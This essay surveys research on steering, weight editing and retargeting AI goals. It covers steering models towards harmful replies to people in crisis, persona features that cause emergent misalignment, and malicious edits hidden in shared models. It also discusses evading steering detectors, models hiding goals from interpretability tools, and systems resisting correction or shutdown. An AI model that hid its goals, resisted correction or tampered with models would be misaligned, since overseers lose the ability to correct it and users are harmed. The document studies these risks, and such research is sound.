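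Conformist roles such as Peacekeeper had almost no effect on Gemma, though they might have been expected to make the models more sycophantic. The results on Qwen are hard to interpret, partly because it sided with the user 84% of the time before steering. This is weaker evidence of asymmetry than Raj's, because Peacekeeper is a separate vector, not Skeptic with its sign reversed. But it does show that choosing the opposite of a useful label doesn't always produce a vector with the opposite effect.

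The labels can also mislead about which direction to steer. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in both models with the Scientist and Contrarian vectors, but they had to add the vectors in Gemma and subtract them in Qwen. Anyone who copied the sign from one model to the other could get the wrong result, whether their aim was alignment or misuse.

### Steering towards harmful conversation

Some researchers steer models towards bad behaviour to study it. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) did this in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* to understand how conversations with AI systems can worsen a person's mental health. Such harm usually develops slowly, so it is hard to observe in a laboratory. The researchers steered three open-weight models towards several harmful traits at once, such as playing down a user's distress, and tested them on messages from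 people in crisis. A language model scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

With the stronger of two settings, Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 4.3 to 3.1 on single messages and from 4.1 to 2.3 in 20-turn conversations. Qwen3-14B's fell from 4.5 to 2.8 and from 4.6 to 1.8, respectively. The steered models did significantly worse than the originals from early in the conversations. Some of the decline reflects damage to the text itself, because Qwen3-14B's coherence score in the long conversations dropped from 98 to 63 out of 100. Llama's dropped only from 95 to 84, so its result is better evidence of a real change in behaviour.

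The steering made the models worse at supporting people without making them more willing to help with obvious crimes, so a standard safety test would have missed the change. When Chia and colleagues gave the steered models 520 openly harmful requests, they produced unsafe answers in less than 1.4% of cases. Llama's rate fell from 5.4% before steering to 0.2% after.

The team then used the steered models to develop protective instructions. The best one raised Llama's average across 60 conversations from 2.43 to 2.88. This was still far below the model's unsteered level, so the instruction in the prompt only partly offset the steering.

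Steering changed a set of traits here. A model can hurt someone by agreeing too readily or taking distress too lightly, without aiming to harm them. Its behavior would look more like pursuit of a goal if it found new ways to discourage the user from getting help after the first had failed. These conversations couldn't reveal that, because the user's messages were written in advance and didn't respond to the model.

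### Agents over many steps

A goal should affect behavior over many steps, so agents are the natural place to look for one. The steering must first last. Xenos and colleagues tested their method in 20-turn conversations. It kept the chosen concept in the model's answers and the text fluent, while other steering methods drifted. By the end, it worked about as well as a standing instruction.

Steering can also change what an agent does next. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) averages the activations from two or three requests for each tool, then adds the difference between two tools' averages to switch the model from one to the other. Subtracting the same vector switches it back. Steering at the last layer couldn't switch between tools whose names both start with "get". *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes a direction that affects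 whether a model calls a tool at all, and finds that it still works on new tasks and interfaces. Both results concern single decisions within a task, and an agent steered to search the web instead of opening a file may still be pursuing the same goal.

The most relevant experiment, in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026), covers whole agent runs. Yap built vectors for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference. He tested them on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in 50 scenarios of up to five turns, where the agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Varying the vectors and their strengths produced 1,800 runs.

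Steering with the autonomy vector cut the agent's questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Questions therefore fell from 78% of its tool calls to about 5%. This matters because an agent that stops asking for permission is harder to supervise.

But the vectors were much less specific than their names suggested. All five mainly shifted whether the agent acted on its own or turned to the user. Even the deference vector made it ask less and do more. The probe for attitude to risk predicted that trait from the activations as accurately as another probe predicted eagerness to use tools, yet steering with the risk vector only suppressed the agent's behaviour without replacing it. So a probe can detect a trait accurately even when steering with the matching vector doesn't control it.

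The agent's behavior also didn't change steadily with steering strength (α). At α = 2, the vector for tool use raised the share of scenarios that ended without a tool call from 38% to 58%. At α = 3, the agent made more than four calls per scenario, mostly web searches. With the autonomy vector, the agent made no tool calls when α was above 5.

The autonomy vector worked when Yap added it while the model was reading the prompt, but had no effect when he added it only while the model was writing. He concludes that the model decides whether to ask or act before it starts to write. Ye and colleagues successfully steered more conventional models while they were writing, so the timing effect may be specific to this model's design, which passes a running summary through many of its layers.

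Yap measured how many calls the agent made and of what kind, not what it was trying to achieve. The user set the task in every scenario, and nothing suggests that the steered agent pursued a different one, though it seemed to check with the user less. The tools also returned prepared answers, so the agent had little chance to show whether it would work around an obstacle.

Of the five traits Yap tested, persistence is the closest to pursuing a goal. He defined it as willingness to retry, vary the strategy and avoid handing the problem to someone else. Steering failed for persistence and one other trait. The persistence probe was the least accurate of the five, and no strength of the vector made the agent persist more, while higher strengths only made it do less.

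## Can a lasting change of objective be written into the weights?

Developers can write a new fact into a model's weights and make lasting changes to its general conduct, but there is no good evidence that anyone has installed an objective of their choice this way. The closest results come from ordinary training, which can accidentally shift a model's whole character, and from a few internal features that partly control this shift.

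A steering vector works only while an operator keeps adding it. *Steer2Edit* (2026) notes that this also complicates deployment, because software for running models quickly is designed for a fixed sequence of calculations. It therefore converts steering vectors into edits to individual components of the network, which require no added steps when the model runs.

Steering can't always be converted exactly into a weight change. Part of a network typically takes an input x, computes F(x) and passes on the sum x + F(x). According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), fine-tuning changes only F, while steering after this step shifts the whole sum. The two methods can therefore produce different behaviour, and training both together worked better than either alone.

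### Replacing one association

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), an early and influential method for changing a single fact in a language model. The researchers first used a method they call causal tracing to look for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" made that answer less likely. The researchers then kept the noise but restored one activation from the normal run. If this made "Seattle" likely again, that activation must have carried information about the fact.

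Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules in the middle layers, which process each token separately.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat such a module as a store of keys and values. The key k is a vector that represents the subject. The module multiplies it by a weight matrix W and gets a value, a vector that represents what the model knows about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor takes three steps:

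1. Find k by averaging the key for "Space Needle" over texts with different openings.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model predict "Paris" but barely changes its idea of what the Space Needle is.
3. Change W so that k returns v.

The third step uses the formula

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Here v − Wk is the gap between the value the developer wants and the one the module returns now. The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Its inverse steers the change away from directions that many other keys use. W' disturbs the other stored pairs less than any other matrix that returns v for k.

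Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so every key returns itself, and the developer wants k = (1, 0) to return v = (0, 1). Then:

- Wk = (1, 0), so the gap v − Wk is (−1, 1).
- C⁻¹k = (1, 0), and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1).
- Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
- Adding this to W gives a W' with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edited key, k, now returns (0, 1). The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1) because it has no overlap with k. But the edit does change the output for keys that partly overlap with k. For example, (0.6, 0.8) used to return itself and now returns (0, 1.4). If another Seattle landmark has a key similar to the Space Needle's, the edit may shift its output towards Paris too.

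Meng and colleagues measured such errors by inserting thousands of false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", into GPT-2 XL. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for related subjects.

| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, other wordings | True answer, related subjects |
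|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed to apply it when the prompt was reworded, while ROME largely avoided both problems. After the edit about Curie, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine but still gave Robert Millikan's field as physics.

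ROME's edits are still shallow in some ways. They work in one direction, so a model that now places the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's landmarks. Huang, Chen and colleagues found a more general weakness when they tested seven editing methods on more than 6,000 factual errors that models had actually made (*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, 2025). On questions that required reasoning from a corrected fact, edited models generally did no better than unedited ones, and often did worse. The exception was a method that put the correct fact in the prompt.

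### Why an objective is harder to replace

ROME needs a key that triggers the association, a value to return, and a way to check the result. For a fact, the subject's name provides the key, the new answer determines the value, and anyone can test the edit by asking a question.

An objective isn't tied to a particular trigger word or a single correct output. Suppose a developer wants a customer-service agent to keep customers informed. This aim should apply whether the customer writes about a refund, a late parcel or a broken kettle, and it may call for an email in one case and a question to the warehouse in another. To check the edit, the developer would have to put the agent in unfamiliar situations and see whether it found ways around obstacles.

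An objective is also useful only if the system works out what follows from it, and fact editing performs worst on this kind of inference. The developer could try to write in the right action for each of a long list of situations, much like correcting the route planner's stored table one cell at a time. But the agent would still follow its old objective in any situation not on the list.

If a network stored its objective in one place and its search read the objective from there, changing it might take an edit as small as one of ROME's. ROME's success doesn't show that any network is built this way, because Meng and colleagues studied only facts about named subjects.

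### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

Retargeting assumes that developers should locate what they want to change in a model and edit it at that location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the same assumption for facts, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a given layer and how well the editing method ROME worked at that layer.

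Editing success was almost unrelated to where tracing located a fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, success was slightly lower for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Some layers are therefore good places to edit almost any fact, wherever tracing locates it.

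Meng and colleagues reported that, averaged over many facts, edits carried over to new wordings best in the layers where tracing effects were strongest. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, which is a more relevant test for someone who wants to change a particular fact.

They then made the editing task more like causal tracing, for example by erasing a known fact or by making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They tentatively suggest that the layers add information to a running total, so an edit to one layer can override what others contribute.

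This result suggests that a developer might be able to change an objective without finding exactly where the network stores it. But overriding an objective doesn't remove it, and the old one could still take effect in situations where the override is weak. The result is also limited to simple facts in fairly small models, and it locates those facts only to within a few layers. A method that found the exact variable a search reads might be a much better guide to editing.

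### Editing what an agent says it would do

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, applied fact-editing methods to moral conduct, with a situation in place of the subject and an action in place of the answer. They call this behaviour editing. In one of their 1,001 scenarios, a student discussing who did what in a group project can either credit her teammates or exaggerate her own part. The researchers edited models towards the better or the worse action. In other scenarios, they edited the model's judgement of an action instead.

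In open-weight models, ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning were highly effective at steering behaviour towards both good conduct and harm. The researchers couldn't change the weights of proprietary models, so they put the new behaviour in the prompt. This worked much better for good conduct than for harm, and newer models generally resisted the harmful instructions more. Prompting and weight editing probably differed because a prompt leaves a model's trained refusals in place, whereas a weight edit changes the network that produces them.

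Edits towards harm and edits towards good conduct also had similar side effects on general ability. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on true-or-false questions was 62.2% before editing, 61.8% after ROME edits towards harm and 61.0% after ROME edits towards good conduct. Across four tests of knowledge and reasoning, no method changed the average score by more than 1.2 percentage points. An ordinary test of ability would therefore probably not detect either kind of edit.

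A single edit also changed the models' answers in scenarios the researchers hadn't edited. Answers about justice and virtue shifted most, and answers about duties shifted less. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to change an agent's moral alignment as a whole. But their formal definition of a successful edit requires all other answers to stay the same, so by that standard the edit is imprecise. In the peer-reviewed version, the charts of this wider shift cover only harmful edits, so it is less clear how far an edit towards good conduct spreads.

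*Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that model editing poses serious and neglected safety risks, describes other cases of such spread. Chen and colleagues (2024) inserted one gender-biased sentence into a model and found more bias in most of the other categories they tested. Hazra and colleagues (2024) inserted an unethical answer, and the model then gave more unethical answers on other topics.

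Youssef and colleagues argue that editing suits malicious users because it takes little compute, is easy to obtain, works accurately and is hard to notice. They also say that model-sharing platforms don't verify what people have changed in the models they upload, and that few institutions are aware of the problem. Their argument is strongest for edits that insert false facts. An edit that worsens a model's general conduct is easier to notice because it changes answers on many topics. Such edits seem hard to notice partly because researchers checked for side effects with tests of knowledge and reasoning, when a test of conduct could reveal them.

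None of this shows that the models acquired a new objective, since they only answered written questions about what they would do or what they thought of an action.

### Adding and subtracting dispositions

A different approach edits all the weights at once but needs no training for the edit itself. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) starts from two copies of a model, one before fine-tuning and one after. The difference between their weights is called a task vector:

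τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original).

A developer can add τ to the original model's weights, usually scaled by a strength α, or subtract it to get the opposite change. Suppose a model has only two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and fine-tuning it on pirate-speak changes them to (1.5, 1.8). Then τ is the change in weights, (0.5, −0.2). Subtracting τ from the original weights gives (0.5, 2.2), which should make the model talk less like a pirate than the original.

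Subtracting a task vector also made a language model produce less toxic text while largely preserving its other abilities. Adding several vectors produced one model that could do several tasks. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later work that used subtraction to reduce untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination.

To remove a bad disposition this way, a developer first has to train a model that has more of it. Arithmetic is also more dependable for adding a disposition that someone has already trained than for removing one, whether that disposition is good or bad. Adding τ at full strength to the original weights recreates the fine-tuned model, so the developer knows the result in advance. Subtracting τ produces weights that no training run has ever reached, so the developer has to test whether they work.

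Combining vectors adds more uncertainty. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that addition works best when the vectors are nearly at right angles, so that they interfere little with each other. Because networks are nonlinear, vectors that interact can produce behaviour that none of them produces alone. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that subtraction can remove a task when the task to be kept is unrelated or contradictory, but only for simple two-way classification. Dispositions are often more closely related than that, so a developer who subtracts flattery might also remove some politeness.

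### Narrow training that changes broad conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The models therefore seem to have learned something about the character of whoever was writing the code, as well as how to write it.

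The shift is broad, but some questions bring out far more misalignment than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict this pattern from the model's activations on each question before the narrow training. They also found that the training shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, as one would expect if the training had changed something the model uses for both.

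Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the broad change. They found no clear case where it did. This is only weak evidence that the two can't be separated, because they tried this with only one narrow task.

### Features that control the shift

One explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of characters from human writing, and that the narrow training strengthens the bad ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder. One feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", pushed the original model towards misalignment more strongly than any other. In the model's training data, this feature responded most to quotes from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts meant to make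 the model treat the assistant as a different kind of character.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended this work to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They compared each model's features before and after training on misaligned data, and found that the training had strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

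They then steered single features to test whether these caused the change. Steering made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and it returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of such answers. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

This is the best evidence so far that a compact internal control can affect a language model's behavior across many topics. A single feature can move the model in either direction without a separate edit for each kind of question. In that respect, the feature resembles the single setting that Wentworth's proposal requires.

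But the control seems to select a character, not an objective. A developer can make a model more like the villains in its training data, but can't use the same feature to specify what the villain should try to achieve. Someone who wanted an objective that no familiar character has would need a different tool. There is also more than one such feature, and the highest rate produced by steering any of them was 62%.

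The narrow training changed the weights, but Vetter and colleagues reversed its effects by steering activations, so the misalignment would presumably return when the steering stopped. A lasting repair would require changing the weights again, perhaps by converting the steering vector into a weight edit, as *Steer2Edit* does.

### Cost, precision and side effects

Youssef and colleagues compare the main ways of changing a fact. The table combines their figures with the evidence on weight arithmetic and emergent misalignment.

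| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Usually thousands of examples | All weights | Can erase other skills or shift unrelated conduct |
| LoRA (cheaper retraining) | Usually hundreds of examples | Adds new weights, about 1% of the total | Similar in kind to full fine-tuning |
| ROME | One example | At most 1% of weights | Small for one edit, but they build up |
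| Weight arithmetic | A fine-tuned model for each disposition | Potentially all weights | Hard to predict when dispositions interact |

Editing is also fast. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that handles many facts at once, changed ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter model in just under three minutes. Another editor, MEND, took less than seven seconds, but someone first had to train a helper network for it.

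Editing does better in these comparisons because the task is to change a fact. The main advantage of fine-tuning for changing an objective is that the trainer needs only examples of the right conduct, and doesn't have to know where the objective is or how the network represents it. Working without that knowledge also makes fine-tuning imprecise, as emergent misalignment shows.

Hundreds of edits can also damage a model, even though a single edit does little harm. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the original version of ROME could cause a model to collapse after a series of edits. A repaired version prevents the sudden collapse, but performance on other tasks still declines slowly as edits accumulate. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) finds that, with most editing methods, even a few dozen edits can make a model less safe. A developer who tried to build an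 objective out of separate associations would probably damage the model long before the edits covered enough situations.

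## What if the edit is slightly wrong, wears off or is resisted?

Even if someone managed to give a capable system a new goal by editing it, the goal might differ slightly from the one they intended or fade as the system kept learning, or the system might resist the change. Developers and attackers would both face these problems.

### Near misses

Wentworth himself warns in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that an almost-right target could be disastrous in a superintelligence. A small error matters more in a capable system because a stronger search finds more unusual plans. Suppose the developers of a customer-service agent want it to keep customers informed, but the concept they select is closer to "customers say they are informed". A less capable agent would pursue either target by writing clear emails. A much more capable one might find that it gets better survey answers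 by rewording the questions or keeping confused customers from taking the survey.

Wentworth would therefore like a target that fails gracefully, so that a system with a slightly wrong goal would still let people correct it.

An attacker can also get the edit slightly wrong. Someone who wants a system to make him rich might end up with one that accumulates money but never gives it to him. This wouldn't protect anyone else, because the system would be pursuing a goal that nobody chose.

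### Why most targets favour staying alive

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem about how a retargetable system behaves across many possible targets. It illustrates the theorem with a simplified game of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. The endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent chooses the one with the highest utility.

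| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The agent survives in four of the six cases. Each row in which it chooses the ghost can be turned into two rows in which it survives, by swapping the ghost's 10 with the value of either fruit. If survival led to 99 different endings instead of two, the agent would choose the ghost in only one arrangement in a hundred.

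The theorem generalises this count. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, here the ghost and the fruits, and let θ be the setting that determines the system's target, here the three utilities. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Whenever θ makes the system favour A, there are n ways of rearranging θ that each make it favour B.
- The rearranged settings are all among those under consideration.
- No two of these rearrangements produce the same setting, even if they start from different values of θ.

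So for any θ, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

The theorem doesn't require the system to be good at pursuing its target. It also covers an agent that picks an ending at random, and one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. But it excludes a "stubborn" agent that goes to the ghost whatever its setting. The route planner with the stored table was stubborn, since overwriting its goal had no effect.

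Turner and Tadepalli describe moving away from the ghost as power-seeking because a living agent has more options than a dead one. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, and could eventually produce agents that seek power over people. In their account, the retargetable procedure is the training process, which takes a reward and produces an agent. A search that developers could retarget by editing would be another such procedure.

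The theorem's "most" counts every rearrangement once, but developers don't choose targets at random. Someone who wants an agent to accept being switched off can choose one of the minority of targets that lead it to do so. The theorem also has little bearing on near misses. If an edit produces the utilities (9, 5, 1) instead of (10, 5, 0), the agent still chooses the ghost. The theorem is more relevant to an edit that misses badly and lands on an arbitrary target. Such an edit would probably give a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off, even by the attacker who edited it.

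### When the concept moves

An edit that works at first can also stop working much later. If a developer aims a search at the direction that represents "what the user intends", the system might, with further learning, come to represent that concept with a different direction while the search stays aimed at the old one.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measured such a move in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. Nabi found the direction that separated reasoning questions from factual ones, then measured it again in a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning. A probe could still separate the two kinds of question perfectly, but the direction had turned by about 63 degrees. A steering vector built before the training would have less than half its length along the new direction. The result covers one distinction in one very small model, and the questions'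 vocabulary alone was almost enough to tell them apart.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar problem with a probe frozen before training. The probe stopped flagging harmful text as the model's representation shifted, although a newly fitted probe could have separated it from harmless text.

Some directions still work after a model is fine-tuned. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data. Fine-tuning can change the layer where the direction for refusing requests is easiest to find. But when the researchers built the original model's direction into the new layer, it cut the success rate of one automated attack by 87%.

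Retargeting a system while it is still training is harder, because its concepts may be only partly formed. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that, early in training, features in small language models went from detecting particular tokens to detecting more abstract grammatical categories, and that this continued after the models' accuracy had levelled off. Good performance is therefore not a reliable sign that a concept has stopped changing.

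In most of these cases, the information was still in the network, so someone with access could find the concept again and repeat the edit. A developer who maintains a system can do this regularly, but an attacker who uploads a tampered model for others to use can't, and has to hope that any training those users do leaves the edit intact.

### How long edits survive

Further training can also overwrite the edit itself. The available evidence concerns edited facts, which are only a rough guide to edited goals. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated data and checked whether the edits still worked. They tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and training method. The table shows results for 100 edited facts, before and after fine-tuning all the weights on common-sense questions. AlphaEdit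 is a newer editing method than MEMIT and is designed to disturb existing knowledge less.

| Model | Editing method | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 86.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 18.0% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 21.8% |

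The same kind of training left almost every edit in GPT-J intact and removed most of those in Llama 2. AlphaEdit's edits were generally easier to remove. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit stores them in directions the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, so training can overwrite them without making the model's other answers worse.

Edited facts also seem less durable than facts a model learned in the ordinary way. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared the two in GPT-2 XL. After editing, the model still gave correct answers for about 80% of the ordinary facts they tested, and fine-tuning hardly changed this figure. The edited facts generally survived less well, although those edited with one method lasted almost as well as ordinary facts in three of the four kinds of training. If goals behave like facts,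 the goal a system learned in training may outlast one edited in later.

The two groups disagree about how to protect an edit. Wen and Zhang found that edited facts lasted as well as ordinary ones when they fine-tuned only the last few of the model's 48 layers and left the edited layer alone. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all of them. The tests used different editing methods and fine-tuning data, so a developer would have to test which result applied to her own system.

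Decay helps against malicious edits, but it is unreliable. A company that downloads a tampered model and fine-tunes it may remove the tampering without knowing it was there. But if the model behaves like GPT-J, the tampering could pass almost unchanged into the company's product. Cheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning only the edited layers removes edits effectively, though it modestly reduces performance on the new task. This is useful mainly to someone who already suspects that a particular part of a model has been edited.

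### Hiding a goal from the tools

If a system has a goal its developers would reject, it has a reason to hide that goal, because they will change it if they find it. If the system could disguise how it represents the goal, the developers might edit the wrong thing and believe they had succeeded. They could use their tools to look for bad goals from the start of training, before the system can hide them, but this would be expensive.

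Present models have some control over what such tools detect. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's representation was weaker when he told them not to think about it than when he told them to, but it was still stronger than normal. The experiment doesn't show that a model would weaken a representation unprompted to protect a goal.

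### Noticing an edit

A system could also resist by noticing that someone had changed it. Lindsey's main experiment, first published in October 2025, tested whether models notice activation steering. He told the models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations. On some trials he added the vector for a word such as "dust", and on others he added nothing. He then asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. A model succeeded only if it reported the injection before it mentioned the word, since otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own text.

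Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and steering strength. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Adding the same vectors while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make it say yes more often, so the vectors weren't simply making it more agreeable.

The prompt probably made the injected concept much easier to notice, because it explained what to look for. When Lindsey injected concepts and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injected concept. A steered model in ordinary use would get no hint.

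Researchers later found the same ability in open-weight models and strengthened it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces it in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to injected vectors and suppress other features that would make the model answer "no". The ability appears only in the later stages of training, when developers train the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the direction that makes the model refuse requests greatly increased its detection of injected vectors, perhaps because training had taught it to deny having thoughts.

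In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs inside a Qwen model that it detected injections, though its answers normally denied them. The model reported far more injections after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect steering, then tested them on concepts that weren't in the training data.

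| Experiment | Model and condition | Injections noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | Baseline |
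| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points above baseline |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, before training | 7.9% | Not comparable |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect steering | 95.5% | 0% |

It is less clear what the models are detecting. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that open-weight models often notice an injection but name the wrong concept, commonly "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that pushed a model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without changing its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. They may therefore be detecting that something is odd rather than that someone has intervened.

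False alarms can also depend heavily on the prompt. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a direction that made a model for text and images report more injected concepts. With the same direction, the model raised a false alarm on only 1 of 12 neutral images under one prompt, but 83% of the time under another.

Even a crude alarm would be useful against malicious edits if it rarely went off by mistake. But it could also interfere with safety tests, where developers sometimes steer a model to see how it behaves, because a model that noticed the steering might behave differently. These experiments all injected concepts into activations while the model ran, so they don't show whether a model would notice a new goal, or a change made to its weights before the conversation started.

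### Recovering from an edit

Noticing an edit doesn't necessarily help a model resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried to steer five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five were easier to steer after being trained to detect steering. In Qwen 2.5 32B, steering succeeded in 21.2% of trials before the training and 34.8% after. Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models produce nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

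The training also worked mainly on steering vectors that pointed in similar directions to those in the training data. Detection fell to almost zero for vectors built by some other methods, so an attacker might evade a trained detector by building the vector differently.

Some models recover from steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation while the steering was still on.

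Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track after going off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%. These figures count only recoveries that the models announced, so they may miss others.

The model seems to have reacted mostly to its own strange text. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the same off-topic openings. The copy restarted more often than the steered model, and about 95% of its corrections were improvements, compared with about half of the steered model's. The text doesn't explain everything, because the steered model stayed on topic better after a restart than after an on-topic opening of the same length supplied by the researchers.

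This kind of recovery would probably offer little protection against a carefully edited goal. An agent that had started to serve someone else's interests could write sensible, relevant text throughout, with nothing that looked like a mistake. Recovery could also interfere with useful steering, since McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish helpful steering from hostile.

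### Corrigibility and its cost

A corrigible system accepts correction from the people responsible for it. It doesn't hide its goals from them, work around their changes or try to stop them from switching it off. For a well-meaning developer, this makes the other failures much less serious, because she can fix a slightly wrong edit when she notices it and repeat one that has worn off. Without corrigibility, a capable system may have a reason to resist her, because it is less likely to achieve its current goal if she replaces that goal.

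An edit meant to make a system corrigible can also be slightly wrong. A system meant to welcome correction might instead aim for nobody to correct it, and the easiest way to achieve that could be to hide its mistakes.

Even perfect corrigibility is risky if it extends to everyone, because a system that accepts every correction also accepts malicious ones, and whoever edits it last determines its goal. A system that resists all editing keeps the goal it had when it began to resist, including any mistakes from training. If an attacker had edited it before then, it would defend the attacker's goal.

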